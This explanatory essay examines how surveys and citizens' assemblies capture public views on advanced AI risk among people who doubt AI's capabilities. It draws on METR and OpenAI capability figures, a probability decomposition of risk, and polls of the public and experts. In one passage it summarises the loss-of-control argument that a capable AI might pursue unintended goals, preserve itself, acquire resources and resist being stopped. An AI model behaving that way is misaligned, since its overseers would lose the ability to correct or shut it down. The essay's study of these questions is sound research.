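# Eliciting public views on advanced AI risk among people who doubt AI's capabilities

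## What is being asked, and why doubt about capability matters

Pollsters, universities, governments and campaign groups ask members of the public how dangerous they think artificial intelligence may become. Some put a few questions to thousands of people online, while others bring several dozen people together for days of briefing and discussion. Much of this work concerns AI more capable than anything now in use. Many respondents doubt that such AI will ever exist, which makes their answers hard to interpret.

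Suppose a pollster asks, "How likely is it that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills a large share of humanity in the next 30 years?" A bookkeeper answers "unlikely" because the chatbot at her firm still muddles invoices, and she does not believe that any successor to it could threaten even a town. A nurse also answers "unlikely". He expects AI to outdo people at most office and laboratory work before he retires, but he thinks governments and companies will keep it under control, much as they have with aircraft and medicines. The pollster records the same answer for both, although the bookkeeper was judging how powerful AI will become and the nurse how dangerous it will be. They would also react differently to the same news. If an AI ran a large firm's accounts for a year without a mistake, the bookkeeper might be alarmed, but the nurse would have expected it.

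Someone else might tick "unlikely" without having thought about the question before. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, told 80,000 Hours that Pew often offers "Not sure" as an option for this reason. She said that around a fifth of respondents choose it on some AI questions.

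### The terms

Advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, whether or not it exists yet. The term covers both artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI usually means a system that does about as well as people across most intellectual tasks, rather than in a single field such as chess or translation. Some researchers and companies compare the system with an average adult, others with a skilled professional. Superintelligence means a system far better than the best people in nearly every field. A respondent can consistently expect AGI and believe superintelligence will never exist, so a pollster who swaps one term for the other changes the question.

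"Catastrophe" also needs to be divided into misuse and loss of control. Misuse is harm that people do with AI, for instance with a weapon it helped them design. Loss of control is harm that AI does by acting against the intentions of the people responsible for it. Respondents may be thinking of neither, or of a film. Yam found that a notable share of people who explained their worries to Pew in their own words mentioned *Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

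Capability doubt is the belief that AI cannot do a stated thing now, or will not do it by a stated date. The present and the future call for different evidence. The bookkeeper's claim that AI cannot handle her firm's invoices is one that she could test this week, though a trial with an old free chatbot would tell her little about the strongest system on sale. Her claim that AI will not do most office work by 2040 is a forecast. Nobody can test it yet, and the same trend line can support more than one answer. A person may also hold one of these beliefs without the other, finding today's systems feeble but expecting strong ones soon, or admiring today's and expecting progress to stall. (Risk doubt, the belief that serious harm is unlikely even if AI has the stated capability, is the nurse's position.)

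### Ways of asking

In an opinion poll, researchers ask a sample that resembles a wider population fixed questions and report what share gave each answer. In a survey experiment, they also give randomly chosen groups different information or wording, so any difference in answers too large to be due to chance must come from what they varied. In a focus group, a moderator leads a conversation among a handful of people, which can show how they reason but not how many others reason that way.

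A citizens' assembly hears evidence, deliberates and agrees recommendations, often over several weekends. Its organisers choose members by lottery (sortition), usually balancing age, sex and other traits. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a representative sample, give participants briefing materials and time to discuss the issue in small groups, then survey them again. The main result is the change in individual opinions, and the group does not have to agree on anything. Both are mini-publics, small groups that reflect a population and study an issue on its behalf.

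AI keeps changing, which complicates all of these methods. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of mostly North American and European research, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn that survey results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing, and that AI is a shifting concept. They draw on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies, the latest from 2023. A person who told a pollster in 2023 that AI could not do a programmer's job was describing different systems from those of 2026, so that answer may have been reasonable then but may need qualifying now.

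### AI in late 2026

How far claims about AI's capabilities need qualifying depends partly on how those capabilities are measured. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives models tasks that people have also done and records how long the people took. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task at which METR predicts the model will succeed with a given reliability, such as 50% or 80%. A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours, not to how long the model runs. Because models fail more often on longer tasks, a model's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon.

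METR published its newest measurements, which cover current public models, on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by the news site The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

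A second measurement uses ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes as challenging AI agents to adapt on the fly to new interactive environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September 2026 with the organisation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games.

A model's score can depend heavily on its harness, the set-up in which it runs. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the effect of letting an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, retain its reasoning from step to step and compact its long history. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI has an obvious interest in a higher score, but the result complicates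 confident claims on either side, since a low score may reflect a poor set-up and a high one may depend on a set-up that few users have.

Doubters have better evidence than that, and much of it comes from the AI companies. The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) succeed at real research work. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. That is fast progress, but the agents still failed at more than half the tasks in both groups. They succeeded in 79% of cases when they monitored training runs, but in 25% when they wrote code for the systems that serve finished models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya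 completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), OpenAI also cautioned that part of the gain may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses such figures to make the sceptics' most detailed recent case. On METR's chart, the 80% horizon had reached four hours by early 2026. Naam calculates that on real tasks inside AI companies, the 80% horizon is only about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after he adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. He estimates that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. Part of the gap arises because METR times people with general programming skill, and Naam grants that a specialist may be up to ten times faster. That would still leave a factor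 of three or four. Staff may also give the agents harder tasks as they come to trust them, which would hold down the success rate while the models improve.

METR's work gives doubters some support. Its March note on modelling assumptions (METR, 2026) judged that errors in the human task times probably inflate the 50% horizons of the strongest models. One correction would cut those horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out a cut as small as zero or as large as 60%. The same errors lower the 80% horizons, so part of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons may be an artefact. The November update added tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that models designed new AI evaluations and that METR's staff, who scored them, considered none useful. Models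 also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In late 2026, AI can often do hours of skilled work on its own, especially where a computer can check the result, so the bookkeeper would be wrong to say it cannot. But OpenAI's figures would support her if she said that nobody should leave AI alone with a morning's work and trust what comes back.

Future capabilities are harder to predict. The researchers most worried about AI have recently brought their forecasts forward. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known forecaster, as expecting an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, meaning a loop in which AI speeds up the building of better AI. The magazine adds that many premises of such forecasts remain hotly contested. The most influential new evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI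 R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), dated 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic, a leading AI company, was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, mostly because of AI's own help. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. But METR's report opens with a warning that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mother Jones reports that when a sceptic made a similar complaint, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is herself alarmed, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. Neither most experts nor members of the public who doubt the forecasts can inspect the best argument for them.

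### Why ask the public, doubters included

If specialists disagree this much, one might ask what a poll of the public could add. The interviewer at 80,000 Hours raised a similar objection with Yam, suggesting that it may be too soon to say what most people believe about AI because they have not thought about it for long. She answered that 95% of American adults have heard at least a little about AI, and that researchers need early readings to measure later change. Her answer is a convincing defence of broad questions about attitudes, but a weaker defence of questions about the distant future, which respondents may be considering for the first time.

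Another reason to consult the public, besides collecting forecasts, is legitimacy. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies argues that AI deployment and governance will both lack legitimacy, and risk a public backlash, unless the people they affect help shape the decisions. Davies is campaigning for a formal role for citizens in international talks and makes strong claims for participation, but OpenAI, an AI developer, also supports the basic point. The September instalment of its *Research acceleration* (2026) says that AGI must be "democratically governed" and that this requires an informed public debate. It is unclear whether a company would accept an answer it disliked.

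Decisions about AI risk also depend on values. An engineer may be able to estimate how often a safeguard will fail, but her training doesn't settle how much risk is worth taking for cheaper medicines, or who should bear it.

The public also knows things that specialists do not. Dreksler and colleagues point out that surveys are especially useful for tracking human and social effects that are hard to measure in other ways. One of Pew's respondents, a schoolteacher, wrote about children who no longer go through the struggle that real learning takes. People who saw high risk raised this kind of worry, about the erosion of human abilities and relationships, more often than loss of control or misuse. Yam's interviewer admitted that few people in the AI industry would put it first.

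Each of these reasons applies equally to people who doubt AI's capabilities, but their views are easily left out. Someone who thinks superintelligence is nonsense will probably find an invitation to spend four weekends on its dangers less appealing. Polls may lose doubters less noticeably, if they abandon a questionnaire whose premise they find silly or if an analyst sets aside their answers as uninformed.

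Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of a population expects advanced AI and 40% doubts it, and that 70% of the first group but 40% of the doubters want a legal limit on AI development. Support in the whole population is then 58%. If half of the doubters don't take part, the organisers will measure support at 62.5%, and if none of them do, at 70%. In general, the error equals the missing share of the population multiplied by the difference in support between participants and non-participants, so a larger sample does not reduce it.

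The error can also run the other way. Some people want strict rules on the use of AI in hospitals or courts because they think it is unreliable, and an assembly without them would understate the demand for regulation. Organisers cannot tell which way their result is biased unless they know who doubts what, and why. Even if the percentages were correct, the absence of doubters would still do harm. If the bookkeeper stays at home, the assembly never hears about the invoices, and she has little reason to accept recommendations from a group in which nobody shared her view.

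## Doubting capability and doubting risk

To work out which doubters an assembly has lost, or what a respondent meant by "unlikely", researchers have to take the answer apart. Probability theory offers a simple way to do it. Let C be a stated capability by a stated date, for instance that AI can do most office work unsupervised by 2040. Let H be a stated harm by the same date, for instance a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. Then:

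P(H) = P(C) · P(H|C) + P(not C) · P(H|not C)

P(C) is the chance that AI gains the capability in time, and P(not C) is 1 − P(C). The bar means "given", so P(H|C) is the chance of the harm if AI gains the capability, and P(H|not C) is the chance of the harm if it doesn't. Someone with strong capability doubt has a low P(C), and someone with strong risk doubt has a low P(H|C). The total always lies between P(H|not C) and P(H|C), and the higher P(C) is, the closer the total is to P(H|C).

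The last term should stay, because AI too weak for C can still hurt people. *Future of AI Research*, a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), gives several cases, none of which needed advanced AI. Romance scammers use AI to change their faces during live calls with their victims. Someone can make a system generate highly toxic molecules by reversing the aim it was built for. A bomber used ChatGPT to help plan his attack. The last term also includes harm from error and over-reliance, such as when a hospital's software discharges the wrong patient and the staff have stopped checking it.

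The size of the last term depends on how H and C are defined. Many people would put the term near zero if H is human extinction, but it could make up most of the total if H is a wave of fraud. A more demanding C also makes the term larger. If C is superintelligence, "not C" includes worlds with AGI, so a person who fears AGI will have a high P(H|not C).

### Two people who give the same answer

Person A puts P(C) at 0.10, P(H|C) at 0.50 and P(H|not C) at 0.01. Person B's figures are 0.90, 0.06 and 0.05.

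A: 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.059

B: 0.90 × 0.06 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.059

A and B both estimate the risk at 5.9%. If a company then demonstrates capability C, A's estimate rises to 50% and B's to 6%. If A and B instead become convinced that C will not arrive in time, A's estimate falls to 1% and B's to 5%.

News about danger, by contrast, affects B more than A. If an accident persuades both of them that P(H|C) is ten percentage points higher than they had thought, A's total rises by only one point, to 6.9%, because A still thinks that C will probably never happen. B's rises by nine points, to 14.9%. A campaigner will therefore achieve little by telling A frightening stories about superintelligence, and even less by showing B impressive test results.

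The jump to 50% rests on the simplifying assumption that the demonstration changes A's mind only about C. P(H|C) is an average over all the ways and times C might come about. If C arrives in 2027, the harm has 13 years to happen before 2040, but if C arrives in late 2039, it has a few weeks. A demonstration would also show who controls the system and how well it follows instructions. A could therefore reasonably end up at 30% or 70%, but would still move much further than B.

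### The four combinations

Some people both expect C and think it dangerous. AAAI summarises one common argument for this view. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want, as King Midas did when he asked that everything he touched turn to gold. A very capable AI is therefore likely to pursue an objective that differs somewhat from the one its makers intended. Almost any objective gives it reason to preserve itself and acquire resources, so its makers may be unable to stop it. The argument depends on C, because people can switch off a weak system whose objective is badly chosen. It also requires that nobody will find and correct the error in time.

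Others reject that premise. Like B and the nurse who compared AI with aircraft, they doubt the risk but not the capability. They may point out that companies lose money when their products go wrong, or that regulators can demand tests before release. Their opponents reply that aviation became safe partly because investigators could study crashes, and that a large enough AI accident might leave nobody to study it. This dispute is as much about institutions as about computers, so an impressive new AI model will not settle it.

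A person can also have capability doubt without risk doubt, as A does. There are good reasons for capability doubt. AAAI says that AI research went through several "winters" because researchers had promised too much, and that the field learned to avoid speculating about the future. A may agree that AI able to outwit everyone would be terrifying and still see no reason to worry about it. A might readily accept a rule that takes effect only if AI reaches C, because A expects it never to apply. B, who expects C soon, might find the same rule a nuisance.

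The remaining group has both doubts. They expect AI to stay a fallible tool, and think that even a much better tool would do what its owners wanted. They can still be worried. For example, someone might put P(C) at 0.20, P(H|C) at 0.02 and P(H|not C) at 0.07, perhaps because she expects power grids and hospitals to rely on software that isn't good enough. Her total is 6%, almost the same as A's and B's, but a convincing demonstration of C would lower it to 2% by reassuring her that the software worked.

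The bookkeeper with the muddled invoices has capability doubt, but a pollster would have to ask her another question to learn whether her answer of "unlikely" also reflects risk doubt.

### Reasons people gave in 2023

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked people who disagreed with a statement about AI risk to explain why. The Center for AI Safety published the one-sentence statement in May 2023, and many prominent AI scientists signed it. It called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed.

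For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (Moss and Sleegers, 2023), the organisation recruited a new sample of 1,101 American adults through an online panel. The 342 who disagreed with the statement briefly explained why, and two researchers sorted their explanations into themes. An explanation could count towards several themes, and the researchers coded only what people had written, not what it might imply. Moss and Sleegers did not have the formula in mind, so matching their themes to its terms takes some judgement.

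| Theme | Share of the 342 who disagreed | Term of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | None |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | P(H) as a whole, with no term specified |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | Mostly P(C), for an early date |
| People will control AI | 8.8% | Mostly the chance of harm given C |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | None |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5% | P(C) or the chance of harm given C, depending on the reason |
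| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% | None |

The formula does not cover the largest theme. The respondent who wrote "It's not nuclear war bad" could have held almost any P(H) below the one for nuclear war. Many of these people were objecting to the statement's own comparison, and Moss and Sleegers point out that they might still support action on AI. The philosopher Chappell (2026) similarly writes in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* that when his colleagues dismiss AI risk, he often cannot tell whether they think the risk is negligible or think people should ignore it even though it is not. The formula can represent the first view, but the second is about what to do, given the risk. Chappell finds both views unreasonable, though among the survey's respondents, a preference for spending on climate change could rest on an ordinary judgement about urgency.

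An answer of "not yet" can express capability doubt or risk doubt. Some respondents did doubt capability. One person could not get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to take dictation reliably and concluded that dangerous AI was not close. But the statement gave no date, and someone who thinks powerful AI is "a ways off" may have a low P(C) for 2030 and a high one for 2080. Moss and Sleegers also noticed that many respondents went straight from "AI cannot do this now" to "we need not worry now". That inference assumes either that AI will not become capable soon or that people could respond in time if it did. The second assumption is a form of risk doubt.

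The "not capable" answers combined two objections. Some respondents thought that no computer was anywhere near intelligent enough, which is a claim about C. Others thought that AI would have no reason to take over because it has no emotions, an objection that would apply even to a very intelligent machine. Most of the "control" answers expressed doubt about risk. One respondent thought that AI "should be easy to program to act in responsible ways", and others trusted regulation.

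At most 26.6% of the 342 gave a reason that might express capability doubt, and that assumes nobody's explanation fell under both "not yet" and "not capable". Fewer than one in ten relied on human control. A campaign to correct one of these beliefs would miss most of the people who disagreed, because they either compared AI with something else or rejected extinction without giving a reason that fits either doubt. The figures also exclude everyone who agreed with the statement, some of whom may have doubted AI's capabilities but still thought the precaution sensible.

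These answers date from August 2023, and some are now outdated. One respondent thought that AI was "just taking information and rewriting it", which was a reasonable view then but describes today's systems poorly. Another had written a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and noted that 39 years had passed. Anyone using that argument today would have to concede that AI has become much more capable, even though it has not destroyed humanity. The sample was also small, young (the median age among those who disagreed was 30) and not weighted to match the population. It is useful for seeing the range of reasons people give, but it cannot show how common each reason is now.

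A newer and much larger set of answers comes from AI researchers rather than the public. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses to a survey from June and July 2024. The question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" received 3,718 written answers. About 3% named existential risk, meaning extinction or a comparable disaster. Nearly a quarter mentioned malicious, inappropriate, excessive or uncritical use of AI. Much of that belongs in the last term of the formula, because it needs no advanced AI. One researcher did not fear a rogue superintelligence, but did fear people who deploy far more "stupid" AI for their own benefit.

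O'Donovan and colleagues take the 3% as a sign that extreme risks receive too much attention. It is good evidence of what researchers put first, but weaker evidence of how likely they think a catastrophe is. The question allowed only one answer, so a researcher who ranked extinction second, behind disinformation, could not say so. The Rethink Priorities figures have the same limitation, since people who put climate change first did not necessarily think AI was safe.

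### Experts have both doubts too

Some experts also doubt AI's capabilities, so ignorance is unlikely to be the whole explanation for doubt, though many of the answers from 2023 contain mistakes about how AI works. AAAI's panel of 24 researchers, which worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, surveyed AAAI's wider community and received 475 responses, two thirds of them from academics. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches (building larger models with more data and computing power) would produce AGI. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on, and only 31% chose robots and other embodied AI, so the 76% may come from considerably fewer than 475 people.

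The question was about one route to AGI. A researcher who thinks that scaling will fail but that another method will succeed within ten years has a high P(C). When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers whether AGI is inevitable, 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and the rest did neither. The two results are compatible, because "inevitable" doesn't imply a particular date or method.

AAAI's respondents seemed to think AGI carries risks. TechSpot reports that 82% wanted AGI to be publicly owned if private companies develop it, to reduce global risks and ethical concerns. If the same people answered both questions, at least 58% doubted that scaling would work and also wanted public ownership (76 + 82 − 100). Yet 70% opposed halting AGI research until full safety mechanisms exist. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who served on the panel, is a clear example of someone who doubts scaling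 but still fears AGI. In TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy*, he calls the vast investments in scaling "misplaced". He is also one of the best-known authors on the danger that AI will pursue goals its makers did not intend.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey that examined both doubts more directly and used an excerpt from Russell's writing. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a large machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. He defined AGI as AI that does better scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, a demanding C.

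Doubts about capability and risk were both common. On capability, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and only 27% agreed that existing machine-learning methods can produce it. On risk, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, and 35% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Even so, 77% thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the percentages refer to the same people, at least 19% thought both that AGI is too distant to worry about and that researchers should worry about catastrophe. These views can be compatible, because some dangers don't depend on AGI. One respondent, for example, thought that neural networks could never produce AGI, but mentioned a network directly controlling a vehicle as an inappropriate use.

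Field found that experts' beliefs formed two clusters. In one, experts saw future AI as a controllable tool with no goals of its own, and in the other, as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. The beliefs that defined the clusters were about goals, control and how serious the danger is, so the main division seems to concern P(H|C) more than P(C). But the belief that AGI is too far away also correlated strongly with other beliefs in the survey, which suggests that experts who have one doubt often have the other.

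Field suspects that unfamiliarity explains some of the doubt. Among respondents who were familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Fear of AI may explain some of this difference, because people who already fear AI are more likely to read about how to supervise it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample also came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. The response rate was about 10%, so Field's percentages are a rough guide at best.

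In O'Donovan and colleagues' data, researchers who considered AGI inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or the control of AI as their main worry (5%, against 1% of those who did not). They were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Those who did not expect AGI were more likely to worry about hype (10%, against 2%). A high P(C) goes with greater fear in some people and greater enthusiasm in others, as one would expect if doubt about capability and doubt about risk are separate.

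These experts were judging the AI of about 2024, and some of their grounds for doubt have weakened since. The Decoder lists poor long-term planning among the faults that the AAAI study identified. METR's later measurements weaken that objection, though OpenAI's results on real research tasks still give it some support. Whether the 76% have been proved wrong is less clear. Companies now also let models spend more time reasoning before they answer, which TechSpot described in 2025 as an alternative to scaling. Doubters could therefore credit the progress to a new method, while believers could call that method another form of scaling. The quickest way to learn what AAAI's members think now would be to survey them again, preferably about a named task and a date, because the field has no agreed definition of AGI or test for it.

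### Does the distinction match how people think?

People may not reach their answers by way of the separate beliefs in the formula. Moss and Sleegers warn that the reasons people write down may be rationalisations, and that someone whose objection is met might continue to object. For example, an interviewer might show the bookkeeper an AI that handles every invoice correctly, and she might reply that somebody would switch it off if it misbehaved. A single interview cannot show whether she had both doubts from the start or is defending a conclusion she reached in some other way.

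Field's survey randomly assigned each expert one of four texts to read, three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article, and asked about the same beliefs before and after. Their opinions barely changed. This is consistent with people fitting new arguments into a settled outlook, but only 87 respondents continued past the reading, so the survey could easily have missed a modest effect.

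Many people also don't think in probabilities. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey, 13% put the chance of extinction from AI at exactly zero. Taken literally, that means they were certain that AI with capability C either will not exist or will not cause extinction, and that weaker AI will not cause it either. Some respondents may have meant this, but others were probably just saying that the idea was silly. Moss distinguishes how worried people are from what they believe will happen, and complains that some well-known polls confuse the two. O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking even AI researchers for the probability of extinction, because they think such questions conceal how uncertain and divided researchers are.

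Those are good reasons to distrust the numbers, but the distinction can do without them. Someone who says "It'll never happen, but God help us if it does" has stated A's position perfectly well. Some of the respondents in 2023 did much the same without prompting, when they wrote that AI might become dangerous far in the future but was too weak to be dangerous now. (Whether people can give a considered answer about a capability they think impossible is a separate problem.)

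More seriously, the boundary between the two doubts depends on how the researcher defines C. Take the belief that AI will only ever do what people program it to do. If C is "AI can do most office work", a person can hold that belief and still expect C, so the belief is risk doubt. But if C is "AI can set its own goals and pursue them", the same belief rules out C, so it is capability doubt. In Field's survey, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own, and a researcher could count them as either kind of doubter. The safest course is to define C by the tasks AI can do and to ask about goals separately, because a phrase like "AI that thinks for itself" mixes the two.

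## What surveys show about doubt and worry together

Field and O'Donovan's team could compare doubt with worry among experts because they asked the same people about both and reported how the answers were related. Pollsters often ask the public about both too, but they usually publish a separate total for each question. Those totals show that worry about AI and doubt about its capabilities are both widespread, but not whether the same people report both.

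### How common capability doubt is

YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 American adults for Yahoo between 23 and 27 October 2025, asking how likely each of five predictions about AI was to come true "at some point in the future".

| Prediction | Very likely | Somewhat likely | Not very likely | Not likely at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence | 22% | 39% | 28% | 11% |
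| AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can | 22% | 42% | 26% | 10% |
| AI will help solve problems such as cancer and climate change | 15% | 45% | 30% | 10% |
| AI will become too intellectually advanced for humans to control | 25% | 38% | 27% | 10% |
| AI will destroy humanity | 20% | 34% | 32% | 14% |

In the first row, 61% of Americans expressed capability doubt by saying it was likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. In the second row, only 36% expressed doubt, and only 10% were firm about it. The first row is about superintelligence and the second is about something close to AGI, so a person can agree with both statements. An organiser who wants to know how many doubters to expect at an assembly therefore has to specify which kind of doubt they mean.

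The question also gave people with no opinion little chance to say so. YouGov reports no "not sure" answers to it, although 13% chose that answer when the same poll asked whether AI would be good or bad for humanity. Some of the "somewhat likely" answers probably came from people who had no real opinion.

In July 2026, YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* (2026) asked 1,110 American citizens to compare today's AI with people. On questions that need factual knowledge, 44% thought AI was better and 18% thought it was worse. On complex reasoning, 33% thought it was better and 28% worse, and on creativity, 25% thought it was better and 37% worse. People who used AI a lot were more likely to think it better in each of the three areas. They may have seen more of what it can do, or they may use it because they already thought well of it.

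It is also hard to tell whether doubt about AI's capabilities is declining. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) notes that long-run, comparable opinion data on AI are rare, and names a recurring YouGov question about whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence as one of the few exceptions. YouGov also asks people to choose words from a list to describe how they feel about advances in AI, which is a looser indicator of doubt. The share choosing "skeptical" fell from 44% in March 2025 (YouGov, 2025) to 38% a year later (YouGov, 2026), barely more than sampling error could produce. The share choosing "concerned" was 47% both times. People who chose "skeptical" may have doubted AI's abilities, its benefits or the companies that sell it, so the fall may not reflect less doubt about its capabilities.

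### Working out the overlap

In the October 2025 poll, 61% thought AI would probably never surpass human intelligence and 53% thought it would probably destroy humanity. (The table's figures for the second belief add up to 54% because of rounding.) At least 14% of the sample must have held both views, because the 39% who did not hold the first cannot account for all of the 53% who held the second. In general, if a share p of a sample holds one belief and a share q holds another, the overlap is at least p + q − 100%, or zero if that is negative. It is at most the smaller of p and q, which here is 53%.

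Based on the totals, anywhere from 14% to 53% of Americans doubted that AI would ever surpass them and still expected it to destroy humanity. Different figures in that range have opposite implications.

| Overlap, as a share of everyone | Doubters who expect destruction | Others who expect destruction |
|---|---|---|
| 14% (minimum) | 23% | 100% |
| 25% | 41% | 72% |
| 32.3% | 53% | 53% |
| 40% | 66% | 33% |
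| 53% (maximum) | 87% | 0% |

Doubters worry less than other people if the overlap is below 32.3%, and more if it is above. The first and last rows are hard to believe, but the second and fourth are both possible. A journalist would therefore be guessing if they wrote either that "most Americans think AI will never outsmart us, so they aren't really afraid of it" or that doubters are the most frightened of all.

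The minimum of 14% is still informative because it doesn't depend on a guess. Sampling error could lower it, but it would still be 8% if both totals were three points too high. These people can hold both views without contradiction. They may expect someone to misuse AI, or an army to let software that isn't clever enough control its weapons, and neither requires AI to surpass human intelligence. Their views fit the last term of the formula, the chance of harm without C.

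Other pairs of answers are harder to reconcile. At least 24% thought that AI would never surpass human intelligence and also that it would become so intellectually advanced that humans could not control it. The simplest explanation is that many people call almost any prediction about AI "somewhat likely", though a few may have been thinking of something like a computer virus, which can be hard to control even though it isn't intelligent. Only 22% called it "very likely" that AI would never surpass people and only 20% that it would destroy them, so these could be entirely different people.

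YouGov's breakdowns by sex, age, race, party, income and vote can't replace the missing figure, but they offer a hint. White and Black respondents were almost equally likely to think AI would never surpass human intelligence (60% and 59%), yet 53% of white respondents and only 30% of Black respondents expected AI's effect on humanity to be mostly negative. Because the two groups doubt AI's capabilities about equally, that doubt cannot explain the gap between them. It could still affect worry within each group. White doubters, for example, might be much less worried than other white respondents.

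### Sweden's sceptics

Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) analysed several beliefs together in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, a survey of the Swedish public. They invited a random sample of 4,046 adults, and 1,026 answered, online or on paper, between June and October 2024. They asked whether AI development would lead to each of six outcomes and, if a respondent said it would, when.

The researchers sorted respondents with latent class analysis, a method that looks for hidden groups behind patterns of answers. They used five of the six questions, which allow 32 different patterns of "will" and "will not". The method assumes that the population consists of a few groups (classes), and that each class has its own probability of answering "will" to each question. It also assumes that within a class, one answer tells you nothing about another. If people who expect mass unemployment also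 tend to expect democracy to decay, the model explains this by placing many of them in the same class. The probability of any pattern is then:

P(pattern) = the sum, over all classes, of (the class's share of the population × the class's probability for each of the five answers, multiplied together)

A computer searches for the shares and probabilities that make the actual answers most likely. Extra classes nearly always improve the fit, so researchers use a score that penalises them. In this study, one common score was best with three classes and another with four. Fors Connolly and his co-authors chose three, partly because three classes were easier to interpret, so the number is to some extent a judgement.

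| Outcome | All respondents | Optimists (46.7%) | Ambivalents (42.2%) | Sceptics (11.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very significant medical advances | 82.6% | 96% | 81% | 33% |
| Very large rise in unemployment | 40.9% | 21% | 70% | 8% |
| Very large improvement in living standards | 40.3% | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| Very large deterioration of democracy | 38.7% | 14% | 69% | 28% |
| Superintelligent machines that humans cannot control | 33.9% | 11% | 65% | about 11% (estimate) |
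| Computers or robots that do all types of job as well as humans | 28.4% | Not used | Not used | Not used |

The sceptics' figure for superintelligence, about 11%, is an estimate from the rest of the row. It is the value that brings the average of the three classes, weighted by size, to about 33.9%. In the other rows, the weighted average differs from the published total by up to half a point. Because the sceptical class is so small, an error of that size would shift the estimate by about five points either way.

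If the estimate is right, the sceptics were far less likely than the ambivalents to expect uncontrollable superintelligence, but about as likely as the optimists. They were also twice as likely as the optimists to expect serious damage to democracy. Fors Connolly and colleagues based that question on misinformation, manipulation of public debate and surveillance, all of which are possible with systems much weaker than superintelligence. The sceptic class had only about 100 people, so none of these percentages is precise. Even so, the sceptics were gloomier than one might expect from their label, since none of them expected AI to make people much better off.

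Most of the Swedish respondents who doubted AI's capabilities were outside this 11%. The survey's plainest test of capability doubt was the question about whether machines will do all jobs as well as humans, to which 71.6% answered "will not". The researchers left this question out of the analysis because they regarded the prospect as neither good nor bad news. Even if everyone in the sceptical class answered "will not", about five in six of the people who gave that answer must have belonged to the other two classes. At least a third of the ambivalents, the most worried class, must also have been doubters, because the class contains 42% of the sample and only 28% expected machines to do every job.

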